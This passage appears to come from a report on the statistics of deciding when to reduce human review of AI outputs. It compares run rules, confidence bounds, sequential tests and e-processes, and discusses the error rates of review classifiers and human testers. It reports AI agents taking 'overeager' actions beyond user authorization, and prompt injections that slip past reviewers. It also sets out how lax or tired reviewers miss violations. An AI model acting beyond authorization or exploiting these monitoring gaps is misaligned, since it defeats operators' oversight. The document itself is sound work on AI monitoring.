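A rule that requires ten clean reviews in a row would reduce oversight of the category with 198 blocks but not the category with one. Yet the upper bound on the violation rate, using the whole record, is about 22 percent for the category with 198 blocks and about 0.47 percent for the category with one. If the 198-block category's violation rate has stayed constant, its first 990 reviews would contain about 21 separate runs of ten or more clean reviews, so one more run at the end is little evidence that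 the rate has fallen.

The nearly clean category would have graduated long ago if the rule had applied from the start, but operators adopt rules partway through. Some also return a graduated category to full review after a single error. Newlin does this when a spot-check finds a material mistake, and the streak restarts at zero no matter how long the good record was.

A criterion can use more of the record and still give recent reviews priority. One way is a *rolling window*, which counts blocks among only the last *W* reviews. A run criterion is a rolling window that permits no blocks, and it can be extended by lengthening the window and permitting one or two. Another way is a *discounted count*, in which each new review slightly reduces the weight of all earlier ones. The table uses a reduction of 0.1 percent per review and shows the case where every later review is clean. It treats the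 weighted totals as ordinary counts in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which is only an approximation.

| Rule, for a tolerable rate of 1% | Category with 1 block in 1,000 | Category with 198 blocks, then 10 clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clean in a row | 5 more reviews | graduates now |
| 299 clean in a row | 294 more | 289 more |
| Upper bound on the whole record | graduates now | more than 21,000 more |
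| At most 1 block in the last 473 | graduates now | about 460 more |
| Discounted count | graduates now | about 3,300 more |
| Upper bound on reviews since a known fix at review 990 | not applicable | 289 more |

If an engineer did repair the second category at review 990, the bound on the whole record is useless because it averages two different systems. The discounted count is better but still slow, because the many old blocks take thousands of reviews to fade. The rolling window recovers in a few hundred reviews and doesn't penalize the nearly clean category for its one recent block, so it is the best of these rules when nobody knows whether or when the system changed. If the operator knows the date of the fix, starting a new fixed sample on that date is better still.

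Rolling windows also have drawbacks. A block counts in full for 473 reviews and then not at all, so a category can graduate on a day when the only change is that an old block dropped out of the window. An operator who recalculates the window after every review also gives the category many chances to pass, just as with a run. Weber and Taneja reduce this problem by using non-overlapping windows for promotion and keeping rolling windows for monitoring. If the operator who wanted 59 clean reviews and stopped after 118 had looked only at reviews 1 to 59 and 60 to 118, a category with a 5 percent violation rate would have passed 9.5 percent of the time, instead of 19 percent with a continuous count.

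### The case for runs

The main advantage of a run is that anyone can check it by counting back through the log. Taneja and Weber considered replacing the reset with a Beta-Binomial posterior, an estimate of the failure rate that rises after a rejection but keeps the earlier history. They kept the counter, partly because an auditor can replay every change of status by counting recorded decisions. But the posterior depends only on the number of approvals, the number of rejections and a starting assumption, so an auditor could replay that too, in a spreadsheet. The operator would still lose a rule that needs no explanation, which matters if the people applying it aren't statisticians.

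A run also gives more weight to recent reviews. After someone corrects a faulty template, reviews of the old template are weak evidence about the new one. If the violation rate was 20 percent before the correction, ten clean reviews right after it are informative, because they would happen 90 percent of the time if the rate had fallen to 1 percent and 11 percent of the time if the correction had done nothing. A rate of 5 percent would often produce them too, so they don't show that the problem is gone.

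This is an argument for restarting the count when the system changes. Newlin restarts it, even if nothing has gone wrong, whenever the task gets a new data source or definition, its audience changes, someone rebuilds a connected tool, or the output shifts more than usual without an obvious cause. An operator with a rate criterion can do the same by calculating the bound only from reviews since the change. Restarting at every block is much harder to justify, because a stable category with a 0.5 percent violation rate produces a block about once in 200 reviews, and that block isn't evidence that the earlier 199 are irrelevant.

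Restarting after each error creates another problem, because a category can repeatedly graduate and return to full review. Under Newlin's rule for internal tasks, with a human checking a random one in five graduated outputs, a task with a 20 percent violation rate runs for about 25 outputs after graduating before a check finds a violation. Four other violations go out unchecked in that time. The task then needs about 42 reviews to earn its next run of ten, and the cycle repeats, so more than a third of its outputs continue to escape full review. Weber and Taneja demote a skill only when its correction rate exceeds a threshold, so that ordinary variation doesn't move it back and forth. Factory inspectors have long used runs in a similar way under a sampling plan that Harold Dodge published in 1943, but they choose the run length and the sampling rate together.

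### How the two kinds of rule compare in document screening

No published experiment seems to compare run and rate criteria for reducing oversight of AI outputs. The closest evidence comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find every study on a question. A database search may return thousands of abstracts, of which only a few percent are relevant. A machine-learning model ranks the abstracts, and screeners read the most promising first, hoping to stop before the end. A common rule is to stop after a certain number of irrelevant abstracts in a row.

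An irrelevant abstract corresponds to a clean review, a relevant one corresponds to a violation, and stopping corresponds to graduation. But screeners have a different goal. They want high *recall*, which means having found nearly all the relevant abstracts by the time they stop.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, simulated screening 100 times on each of 21 collections that researchers had already screened in full. They set a recall target of 95 percent and compared the run rule with two statistical tests. In the random-sampling test, screeners stop following the model's order at some point and draw at random from the remaining abstracts. They finish when so few of the sampled abstracts are relevant that a recall below 95 percent would be improbable. The other test treats the abstracts most recently read in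 the model's order as a random sample and applies the same calculation.

| Stopping rule | Simulations that missed the 95% target | Average share of work saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant in a row | 39% | 41% |
| Random-sampling test | 3.3% | 15% |
| Same test on the model's ranking | 0.95% | 17% |

The run rule saved more than twice as much work because it often stopped too soon. A run of 200 was also unreliable. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen object that the run rule ignores uncertainty and gives no way to choose the run's length. Both objections apply equally to a rule of ten clean reviews. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they repeat their own test after every document without formally correcting for the repetition, but this did little harm in their simulations.

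*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader comparison, ran 15 stopping methods on 223 simulated screenings of 81 collections. Rules based on consecutive irrelevant abstracts stopped with an average recall of only 34 or 35 percent. A rolling-window rule, which stops when the share of relevant abstracts among the most recent ones falls below a threshold, averaged 76 percent recall, but its results varied very widely. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test was the only method that never missed its target. It was cautious, and after reaching the target it screened another 23 to 37 percent of the remaining abstracts on average.

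The 34 percent figure needs some care because Repke and colleagues averaged over many settings of each rule, including run lengths a sensible screener wouldn't choose. They reply that screeners in a live project can't know which setting is right. One of the team, Müller-Hansen, also co-designed the method that came out best.

Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, looked for a run of irrelevant abstracts long enough to justify stopping. In 35,000 simulations on five collections, they measured the longest gap between relevant abstracts, because a reviewer who stops after a fixed run will miss nothing only if that run is longer than the gap. The longest gap averaged 2 percent of the abstracts in one collection and 31 percent in another, and it reached 61 percent in the worst simulation. No single run length suited all five collections. Missing nothing is a strict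 standard, but the runs people use in practice are far shorter than these gaps. Kempny and colleagues cite a review of more than 35,000 studies whose team stopped after 100 irrelevant ones in a row, about 0.3 percent of the total, and later found relevant studies among those it had skipped.

One reason for the early stops is that relevant abstracts come in clusters. Repke and colleagues observed long plateaus in which the model had exhausted one group of similar studies but not yet reached the next. Most stopping methods stopped too early, during a plateau. A category of AI outputs could behave the same way if violations occur only with one kind of request and that kind hasn't come up lately.

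The error rates don't carry over to AI outputs. In one of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's collections, the screeners' test had to rule out three relevant abstracts among the 5,029 still unread. Three violations in 5,029 outputs would be a rate of 0.06 percent, which many operators would accept. But screeners have an advantage that operators lack. The model puts the relevant abstracts first, so the rest of the pile should get steadily cleaner, whereas nobody sorts an AI system's outputs so that the violations come early.

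Researchers in this field have mostly responded by no longer relying on a run alone. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) recommends rules based on a random sample when someone needs a statistical guarantee, as in some legal cases. For everyday use, Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, combine a run with other conditions. *The AI risk repository*, a database of risks from AI, followed their procedure for its literature search. The team stopped screening only after it had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row, found all the key papers it already knew of, screened more than 10 percent of the records, and screened at least twice as many records as it estimated to be relevant.

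An operator can similarly combine two conditions, graduating a category when the upper bound since the last known change is below the tolerable rate and the last 20 reviews are clean. The second condition can't make false graduation more likely. It would rarely delay a good category, since one with a 0.1 percent violation rate has a block among its last 20 reviews only 2 percent of the time. If the rate had recently jumped to 20 percent, the last 20 reviews would include a block 99 percent of the time. If it had jumped only to 5 percent, they would include one 64 percent of the time.

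## Can the record be checked after every review?

Few operators choose a sample size in advance and wait until they reach it. Instead, a dashboard recalculates the upper bound after each review, and someone reduces oversight of the category on the first day the bound looks good. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*, and it breaks the guarantee behind an ordinary 95 percent bound. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) explains that an ordinary interval's guarantee applies only to one sample size declared in advance, and no longer holds when the data determine the sample size.

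Suppose the tolerable rate is 1 percent and the operator checks the Clopper-Pearson bound after every review. We have already covered a category's second chance at review 473. The table assumes a true rate of 1 percent and adds the next four points at which the bound can reach 1 percent.

| Review | Violations so far | Chance of graduating at this point | Total chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
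| 473 | 1 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 1.4% | 10.7% |
| 913 | 4 | 1.1% | 11.8% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 0.9% | 12.8% |

Each row on its own is a valid test with a 5 percent error rate, but an operator who watches all six and acts on the first favorable one makes an error 12.8 percent of the time. That rate keeps rising slowly and reaches about 15 percent by review 1,441. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) cites the general result that someone who checks an ordinary significance test continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. A category exactly at the tolerable rate would therefore graduate eventually.

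### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s for factory inspectors, who wanted to stop testing a batch as soon as the evidence was clear. His *sequential probability ratio test* compares two violation rates and allows for a check after every item. Huang (2024), in *A New Sampling Method Base on Sequential Tests with Fixed Sample Size*, sets out the steps for defective parts. For a category of AI outputs they are:

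1. Choose an acceptable rate, at which the category ought to graduate, and an unacceptable rate, at which it ought not to. Take 0.5 percent and 2 percent.
2. Choose the two error rates. Take 5 percent for graduating a category at 2 percent, and 5 percent for holding back a category at 0.5 percent.
3. Start a score at 1. After each review, multiply it by the probability of that result at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. A clean review multiplies the score by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. A violation multiplies it by 0.02/0.005, or 4.
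4. Graduate the category if the score falls to 0.05/0.95, which is 1/19.
5. Stop and keep the category under full review if the score rises to 0.95/0.05, which is 19. Otherwise, review the next output.

Each clean review lowers the logarithm of the score by 0.01519, so with no violations the score reaches 1/19 after 194 clean reviews (ln 19 / 0.01519). A violation quadruples the score, which takes about 91 more clean reviews to offset. The category therefore graduates after 286 clean reviews if there has been one violation, or 377 if there have been two. If three violations occur within the first 82 reviews, the test ends and the category does not graduate.

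The boundaries are slightly approximate because the score usually overshoots them. In this example, a category at 2 percent graduates about 5.1 percent of the time, and a category at 0.5 percent fails about 3.1 percent of the time.

A fixed-sample test with the same two 5 percent limits needs 523 reviews and allows up to five violations. Wald's test takes about 335 reviews on average at a 0.5 percent violation rate and about 214 at 0.1 percent. No test with the same error rates has a lower average at the two chosen rates. But about 14 percent of categories at 0.5 percent are still undecided after 523 reviews. Huang adds a maximum sample size for this reason. An operator who does the same should treat a category that is still undecided at that maximum as not graduated, since that can't increase false graduations.

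The test guarantees nothing about a category whose true violation rate falls between the two rates it compares. For example, a category with a 1 percent rate graduates about 60 percent of the time. An operator who can't tolerate 1 percent has to set the unacceptable rate there. With an acceptable rate of 0.1 percent, graduation then takes 326 clean reviews, plus about 254 more for each violation.

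Under a rule that requires 194 clean reviews in a row, a violation at review 190 erases 189 clean reviews, while one at review 5 erases only four. Under Wald's test, a violation at either point adds 91 to the number of clean reviews still needed.

For good categories, the two rules take about the same number of reviews. At a 0.5 percent error rate, getting a run of 194 clean reviews takes 329 reviews on average, and Wald's test takes 335. For bad categories, with a 2 percent error rate, the run rule takes about 2,470 reviews on average to graduate a category. Wald's test rejects 95 percent of these categories and takes about 245 reviews on average to reach a decision.

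### How much more testing after a failure?

The same question arose over the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a test meant to show, with 99 percent confidence, that the software fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, which are situations where the reactor has to be shut down. They calculate that the software must handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If it fails, engineers must find and fix the fault, and the regulator must decide how much failure-free operation to require after that.

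One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. Its supporters considered this conservative because it gives no credit for the demands the software handled successfully before it failed. Littlewood and Wright object that it also ignores the failure itself and, like any rule that requires only a run of successes, would eventually pass software that nobody had fixed.

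They propose two Bayesian alternatives, both of which start from the assumption that every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The first keeps the original requirement and counts the whole record, including failures. One failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 6,635, and two raise it to 8,402. The second instead requires a 99 percent chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. That also takes 4,602 demands with no failures, but 9,229 with one.

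| First failure occurs on demand | Further demands if the test simply restarts | Further demands under the bound rule | Further demands under the prediction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the bound rule, an early failure lengthens the next test and a late one shortens it. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule because it always requires a longer test than the original. They also argue that users care how the system will perform, which a bound on the failure rate doesn't directly predict.

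The prediction rule is so much stricter because each failure requires about as many additional demands as the whole original test. After *j* failures in *N* demands, the chance that the next *m* all succeed is roughly (*N*/(*N* + *m*)) raised to the power *j* + 1, so *N* has to grow in proportion to *j* + 1 to keep that chance at 99 percent. Applied to a category of AI outputs, the same formula gives a 95 percent chance that the next 15 outputs will all be acceptable after 299 clean reviews. With one violation on the record, the same assurance takes about 607 reviews.

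The bound rule is almost identical to checking a Clopper-Pearson bound after every demand, so it has the same weakness. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000 and repairs made no difference, the software would pass about 2.7 percent of the time, instead of 1 percent, by the time the rule has allowed four failures. In Bayesian terms, the 99 percent still holds on average over systems drawn from the starting assumption, whenever testing stops, but this helps only if that assumption is realistic. An operator whose categories have failure rates clustered just above the tolerable rate will see more false graduations.

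Littlewood and Wright also assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged, because a single fault may account for very little of it. They admit that their model can't represent a repair that raises the rate. Rewriting a prompt can change every output in a category, so the operator should still start a new sample after a change like that. As with the reactor, the new test should be at least as strict as the old one, and stricter if the first violation came early.

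### Bounds that hold at every moment

A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one for each review, with a 95 percent chance that all of them are correct. An operator can therefore check the record at any time, stop for any reason and still rely on the latest bound.

The usual method is a betting game. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the violation rate is at least 1 percent. Before each review, the bettor picks a bet size, λ, between 0 and 1. A clean review multiplies the money by 1 + 0.01λ, and a violation multiplies it by 1 − 0.99λ. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, the bettor breaks even on average, and if it is higher, the bettor loses on average. In either case, the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. If the bettor reaches $20, the operator can rule out a rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, no matter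 how often anyone checked the record.

The bettor's money is called an *e-value*, and its history is an *e-process*. Zhou and colleagues treat Wald's score as the simplest example. The reciprocal of the score from the worked example is the money of someone who bets against a 2 percent rate with λ at about 0.77. An operator could drop the rejection boundary and graduate the category when this money reaches $20, which takes 198 clean reviews instead of 194. The chance of graduating a category with a 2 percent rate would then be at most 5 percent, even if the reviews never ended.

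The bet size, λ, determines how many extra clean reviews each violation requires. To beat a 1 percent rate, a bettor with λ = 1 needs 302 clean reviews, three more than the fixed sample of 299, plus 463 for each violation. With λ = 0.5, the bettor needs 601, plus 137 for each violation. Nobody knows the best size beforehand, so Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, spread the money evenly over all sizes from 0 to 1. To get an upper bound on the violation rate, they play the game against every candidate rate at once and take the highest rate that the bettor hasn't yet beaten.

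The table applies this even spread to a constant violation rate and compares the total number of reviews needed to rule out a rate of 1 percent. The figures for Wald's test use an acceptable rate of 0.1 percent and apply only if the test hasn't already ended in rejection.

| Violations in the record | Fixed sample, chosen in advance | Wald's test | Always-valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 326 | 454 |
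| 1 | 473 | 581 | 682 |
| 2 | 628 | 837 | 881 |

Being able to check the record at any time takes 40 to 52 percent more reviews than a fixed sample. A simpler method is to plan five checks and use a 99 percent bound at each, which keeps the total error to 5 percent. But that takes 459 clean reviews, and the always-valid bound needs no more than that while allowing unlimited checks.

### Uses in AI evaluation

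Li and colleagues use their bound to decide when developers can stop testing an AI system before release. The bound is an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure testers haven't seen before. Unlike the violation rate, this chance falls as testers discover more kinds of failure, even if the system never improves. The bound stayed above the true value throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3 percent of 1,000 simulated test campaigns, against a target of 95 percent. The campaigns drew from 4,961 real sessions with coding agents. The bound was also tighter than an older formula that is valid only at a single sample size. An AI judge supplied the failure labels, so the simulations test the statistics but not the quality of the labels.

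Zhou and colleagues let an automated auditor choose which cases to check next as well as when to stop. They audited a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 types of information. The auditor learned to concentrate on the types with low accuracy. Its test could show that some part of the pipeline was less than 83 percent accurate, while keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. Passing such an audit proves less than failing it, because a weak auditor may miss the problem. An operator also can't use results from this kind of targeted search to estimate a category's overall violation rate.

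E-processes can also monitor a single task while an agent is doing it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor called E-valuator, which scores each step and raises an alarm when the evidence that the task will fail passes a threshold. In practice, the monitor must learn from past tasks what success and failure look like, which weakens the exact guarantee.

### Choosing a procedure

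A fixed sample suits an operator who can commit to a number of reviews and wait until they are finished to decide. It needs the fewest reviews for a given number of violations, and an auditor can check it with one formula. It is also the safest choice when outputs arrive in sorted batches, because sequential tests assume that early outputs resemble later ones. Littlewood and Wright's reactor tests ran similar demands one after another, so testers had to finish the whole set before applying the rule. Even in benchmark testing, where shuffling is easy, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that one widely used evaluation framework does not shuffle by default.

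Wald's test suits a busy category in which software updates the score and applies the decision automatically. It saves the most time when a category is clearly good or clearly bad. The operator must set both rates beforehand and accept any rejection, since restarting the test after each rejection would bring back the problem of unlimited attempts.

The always-valid bound suits the operator with the dashboard, especially if several people can decide to reduce oversight of a category or the tolerable rate may change after the reviews begin. At 20 outputs per working day, the extra 155 clean reviews take less than eight working days. At ten outputs per week, they take more than fifteen weeks, so a fixed sample is better if people can wait until it is complete before acting.

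## What does a block rate show when the reviewer makes mistakes?

The tests described so far treat every block as a violation and every clean review as an acceptable output. But reviewers block some harmless outputs and miss some violations. False blocks make a category look worse than it is and missed violations make it look better, so an operator needs to know how often each happens before drawing conclusions from a block rate.

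### From block rate to violation rate

A share *p* of a category's outputs are violations, and the reviewer blocks a share *s* of them. The other 1 − *p* are acceptable, and the reviewer blocks a share *f* of those. The block rate is the sum of the two:

*b* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

In the invented table of 1,000 outputs near the start, this is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.0102 × 0.98, or 2.5 percent. Solving for the violation rate gives

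*p* = (*b* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It has long been used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator is the observed block rate minus the block rate you would expect if there were no violations. The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is the rate at which the reviewer blocks violations minus the rate at which it blocks acceptable outputs.

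The estimate is useless when *s* and *f* are equal, because the block rate is then the same whatever the violation rate. It is unreliable when they are close. If *J* (*s* − *f*) is 0.1, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the block rate changes the estimated violation rate by 1 percentage point.

The estimate can also be negative. Suppose the reviewer blocks 0.4 percent of acceptable outputs and catches 83 percent of violations, and 1,000 reviews include two blocks. The formula gives (0.002 − 0.004)/(0.83 − 0.004), or −0.24 percent, because the reviewer happened to make fewer false blocks than its average of four. With this reviewer and 1,000 reviews, the estimate would be negative about 43 percent of the time in a category with no violations and 29 percent of the time at a violation rate of 0.1 percent. The usual practice is to report a negative estimate as zero, but that doesn't show that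 the category has no violations, so the estimate still needs an upper bound.

### Blocks in a category with no violations

The two error rates in that example come from Anthropic, which published them in March 2026 for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier had a false-block rate of 0.4 percent on 10,000 real tool calls (requests by the agent to run a command or use some other tool) from Anthropic employees' sessions. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

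The table applies these two rates to categories of different quality.

| True violation rate | Block rate | Share of blocks that are true catches | Chance of no blocks in 299 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 17% | 24% |
| 0.5% | 0.81% | 51% | 9% |
| 1% | 1.23% | 68% | 2.5% |

A category with no violations gets through 299 reviews without a block only 30 percent of the time. If graduation requires 299 clean reviews in a row, that category would need about 580 reviews on average. At a violation rate of 0.1 percent, only about one block in six catches a real violation, and the block rate is hardly different from that of a category with no violations.

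The simplest remedy is to have a person check each block and count only the confirmed violations. This takes little work, because 299 reviews of a harmless category produce about 1.2 blocks on average. If the person judges correctly, false blocks no longer affect the result, and the operator can apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to the confirmed violations to get an upper bound on *sp*, the rate of caught violations. Dividing that bound by *s* gives an upper bound on *p*.

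### How much 52 cases can tell you

Dividing by *s* is only safe if you know *s*, and 52 cases are too few to estimate it precisely. A miss rate of 17 percent is about 9 misses in 52. (Anthropic's rates may be averages over several runs, since the 6.6 percent it gives for an earlier stage of the classifier doesn't match any whole number of misses.) With 9 misses, the two-sided 95 percent interval for the miss rate is 8 to 30 percent, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 70 to 92 percent.

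For 299 reviews with no confirmed violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1.1 percent if the catch rate is 92 percent and 1.4 percent if it is 70 percent. But to have 95 percent confidence in the whole calculation, an operator has to allow for the chance that either the record or the test of the reviewer is misleading. Allowing a 2.5 percent chance for each raises the bound to 1.8 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes 528 reviews with no confirmed violations.

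The interval accounts only for chance variation. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. Overeager actions that nobody noticed aren't in the set, and they may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

The false-block rate is measured much more precisely, because about 40 blocks in 10,000 calls gives an interval of 0.29 to 0.54 percent. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which calls were harmless. If some of the blocked calls were real violations, the true false-block rate is lower.

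### Clean records from lax reviewers

An operator can lower the block rate by making the reviewer less strict. Auto mode's classifier has two stages. A fast filter, which is told to block when in doubt, examines each action first, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured the filter alone and then both stages together:

| | False-block rate | Miss rate on 52 real overeager actions | Block rate for a category at 1% |
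|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 1.2% |

Adding the second stage makes sense because few people would put up with a tool that blocks one harmless action in twelve. But someone watching only the block rate would see it fall by almost seven-eighths, even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed and more of its violations were getting through.

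A reviewer that passed everything would give every category a perfect record. More generally, when the reviewer blocks nothing, the upper bound on the violation rate is the ordinary bound divided by *s*, the share of violations the reviewer catches. If the reviewer misses half of all violations, the bound doubles, so it takes about twice as many clean reviews to support the same claim.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to plan audits of tests for AI agents. The reviewers are AI "scanners" that read transcripts of agents taking the tests and look for flaws, such as a correct answer left where the agent could find it. Ruling out a flaw in more than 5 percent of transcripts requires 59 clean transcripts with a perfect scanner, about 75 with one that catches 80 percent of flaws, and 119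 with one that catches half. (The paper's figures for a 2.5 percent rate, 99 and 199, fit a rate of 3 percent. The formula gives 119 for a perfect scanner and 239 for one that catches half.) The calculation assumes that someone verifies each flag, so there are no false positives.

Mohl and colleagues' own results suggest that the 50 percent catch rate they assumed, and called conservative, was optimistic. They tested two models on four kinds of flaw, and in five of the eight combinations the scanner caught less than half of the flaws. Estimated catch rates ranged from 93 percent, for GPT-5.4 looking for questions that an agent could guess, to 17 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 looking for broken tools. At 17 percent, ruling out a 5 percent rate would take 351 clean transcripts.

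OpenAI's figures for Auto-review show why an approval rate can't be interpreted without both error rates. Trębacz and colleagues measured a 99.1 percent approval rate on actions that users had already approved. If the users were always right, there were no violations and the false-block rate was 0.9 percent. If the users approved actions without checking them and every denial was correct, the violation rate was 0.9/0.903, or about 1 percent, assuming that Auto-review catches 90.3 percent of violations.

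The 90.3 percent comes from synthetic cases of overeager behavior, which Trębacz and colleagues used because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Auto-review's catch rate also depends on what the test includes. It denied 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt injections (attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads) when the test covered remote code execution and two kinds of data theft. Adding destructive deletions and data tampering lowered the rate to 90.2 percent. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. If so, the test may have counted actions as violations that the policy should allow, so an operator has to decide what the policy allows before measuring *s*.

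Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent test of auto mode, using tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorized. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A miss rate from tasks with unclear authorization is useful for a category full of vague requests, but would probably be too high for one in which users give precise instructions.

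### How often people catch dangerous commands

Human review is also an imperfect standard. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior was of interest. Once in each session, a permission prompt displayed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never actually ran.

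The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate didn't change with the length of the session.

If the reviewer catches violations at the testers' rate, 299 clean reviews put the upper bound on the violation rate at about 7 percent, not 1 percent. The table applies the same correction to the other catch rates. It treats each catch rate as exactly known and assumes that the record contains no false blocks.

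| Reviewer and test | Catch rate | Upper bound after 299 clean reviews | Clean reviews to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| Auto-review, synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | 1.1% | 331 |
| Auto mode, commands planted in the tester study | 89% | 1.1% | 336 |
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 83% | 1.2% | 360 |
| Scanner that misses half | 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
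| Paid testers, all sessions | 13.6% | 7.3% | 2,205 |
| Paid testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 20% | 5,990 |

At these catch rates, a short run of human approvals is very weak evidence that a category is safe. Newlin's rule uses runs of ten and twenty. Even if every output in a category were a violation, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of violations would approve ten in a row 23 percent of the time and twenty in a row 5.4 percent. Someone who reads a customer email carefully before sending it will do far better than the testers did, but the rule has no check that anyone is reading carefully.

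The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so the study probably understates how often engineers would stop a command that threatened their own work. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether a few testers would catch such commands reliably or most would occasionally catch one by luck. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in these sessions, and a high catch rate is less impressive if it comes with many false blocks.

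Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he "absolutely" accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts. But he pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection.

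Using both kinds of reviewer would have helped little. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so together they would have stopped 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for auto mode alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were apparently hard for both, so an operator can't calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying the two separate rates.

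### Audits and planted violations

An operator can learn how often its reviewer makes mistakes by rechecking real outputs, or by planting violations and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

Rechecking blocks gives the false-block rate. Rechecking a random sample of passed outputs gives an estimate of how many violations the reviewer missed. Suppose the reviewer blocks 48 of 10,000 outputs, and a person confirms 8 of the blocks as violations. An auditor then rechecks 1,000 of the 9,952 passed outputs and finds one violation. That suggests the reviewer missed about 10 in total, so it caught 8 of 18, or 44 percent. But one violation is too few for a precise estimate, and the catch rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 97 percent.

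The audit is much more informative about the violation rate. It shows with 95 percent confidence that violations, including the 8 that were caught, make up no more than about 0.55 percent of the 10,000 outputs. If the operator only wants to know whether the rate is below 1 percent, there is no need to estimate the catch rate.

Auditors need to be better than the reviewer they check. Mohl and colleagues caution that their human graders may have missed flaws in long transcripts. An AI auditor from the same family as the reviewer may miss the same errors. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of plausible but incorrect program changes, and used models from the same family to classify the reasons the reviewers gave. It acknowledges that models can favor outputs like their own.

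The auditor can find more violations with the same effort by sampling blocked outputs more heavily than passed ones, but the results then need reweighting. Mohl and colleagues aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark, and weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented. Graders confirmed unclear answer formats in 20 transcripts, of which GPT-5.4 had flagged 14, an unweighted catch rate of 70 percent. The reweighted estimate was 25 percent, because each unflagged transcript in the sample represented many more that nobody had checked.

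A usable estimate of the catch rate requires roughly 100 confirmed violations, according to Mohl and colleagues. If the true catch rate is 85 percent, an estimate based on 100 violations has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. To find that many, an operator would have to check about 1,000 randomly chosen outputs if 10 percent of outputs are violations, and about 100,000 if 0.1 percent are. Mohl and colleagues struggled to find 100 even though they oversampled flagged transcripts.

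Planting violations solves this problem, because the operator can create as many as the test requires. If the reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted violations, the operator can be 95 percent confident that its catch rate on violations of that kind is at least about 84 percent. The operator should make sure the planted outputs can't take effect, as the vendor did in the tester study, and leave them out of the category's record.

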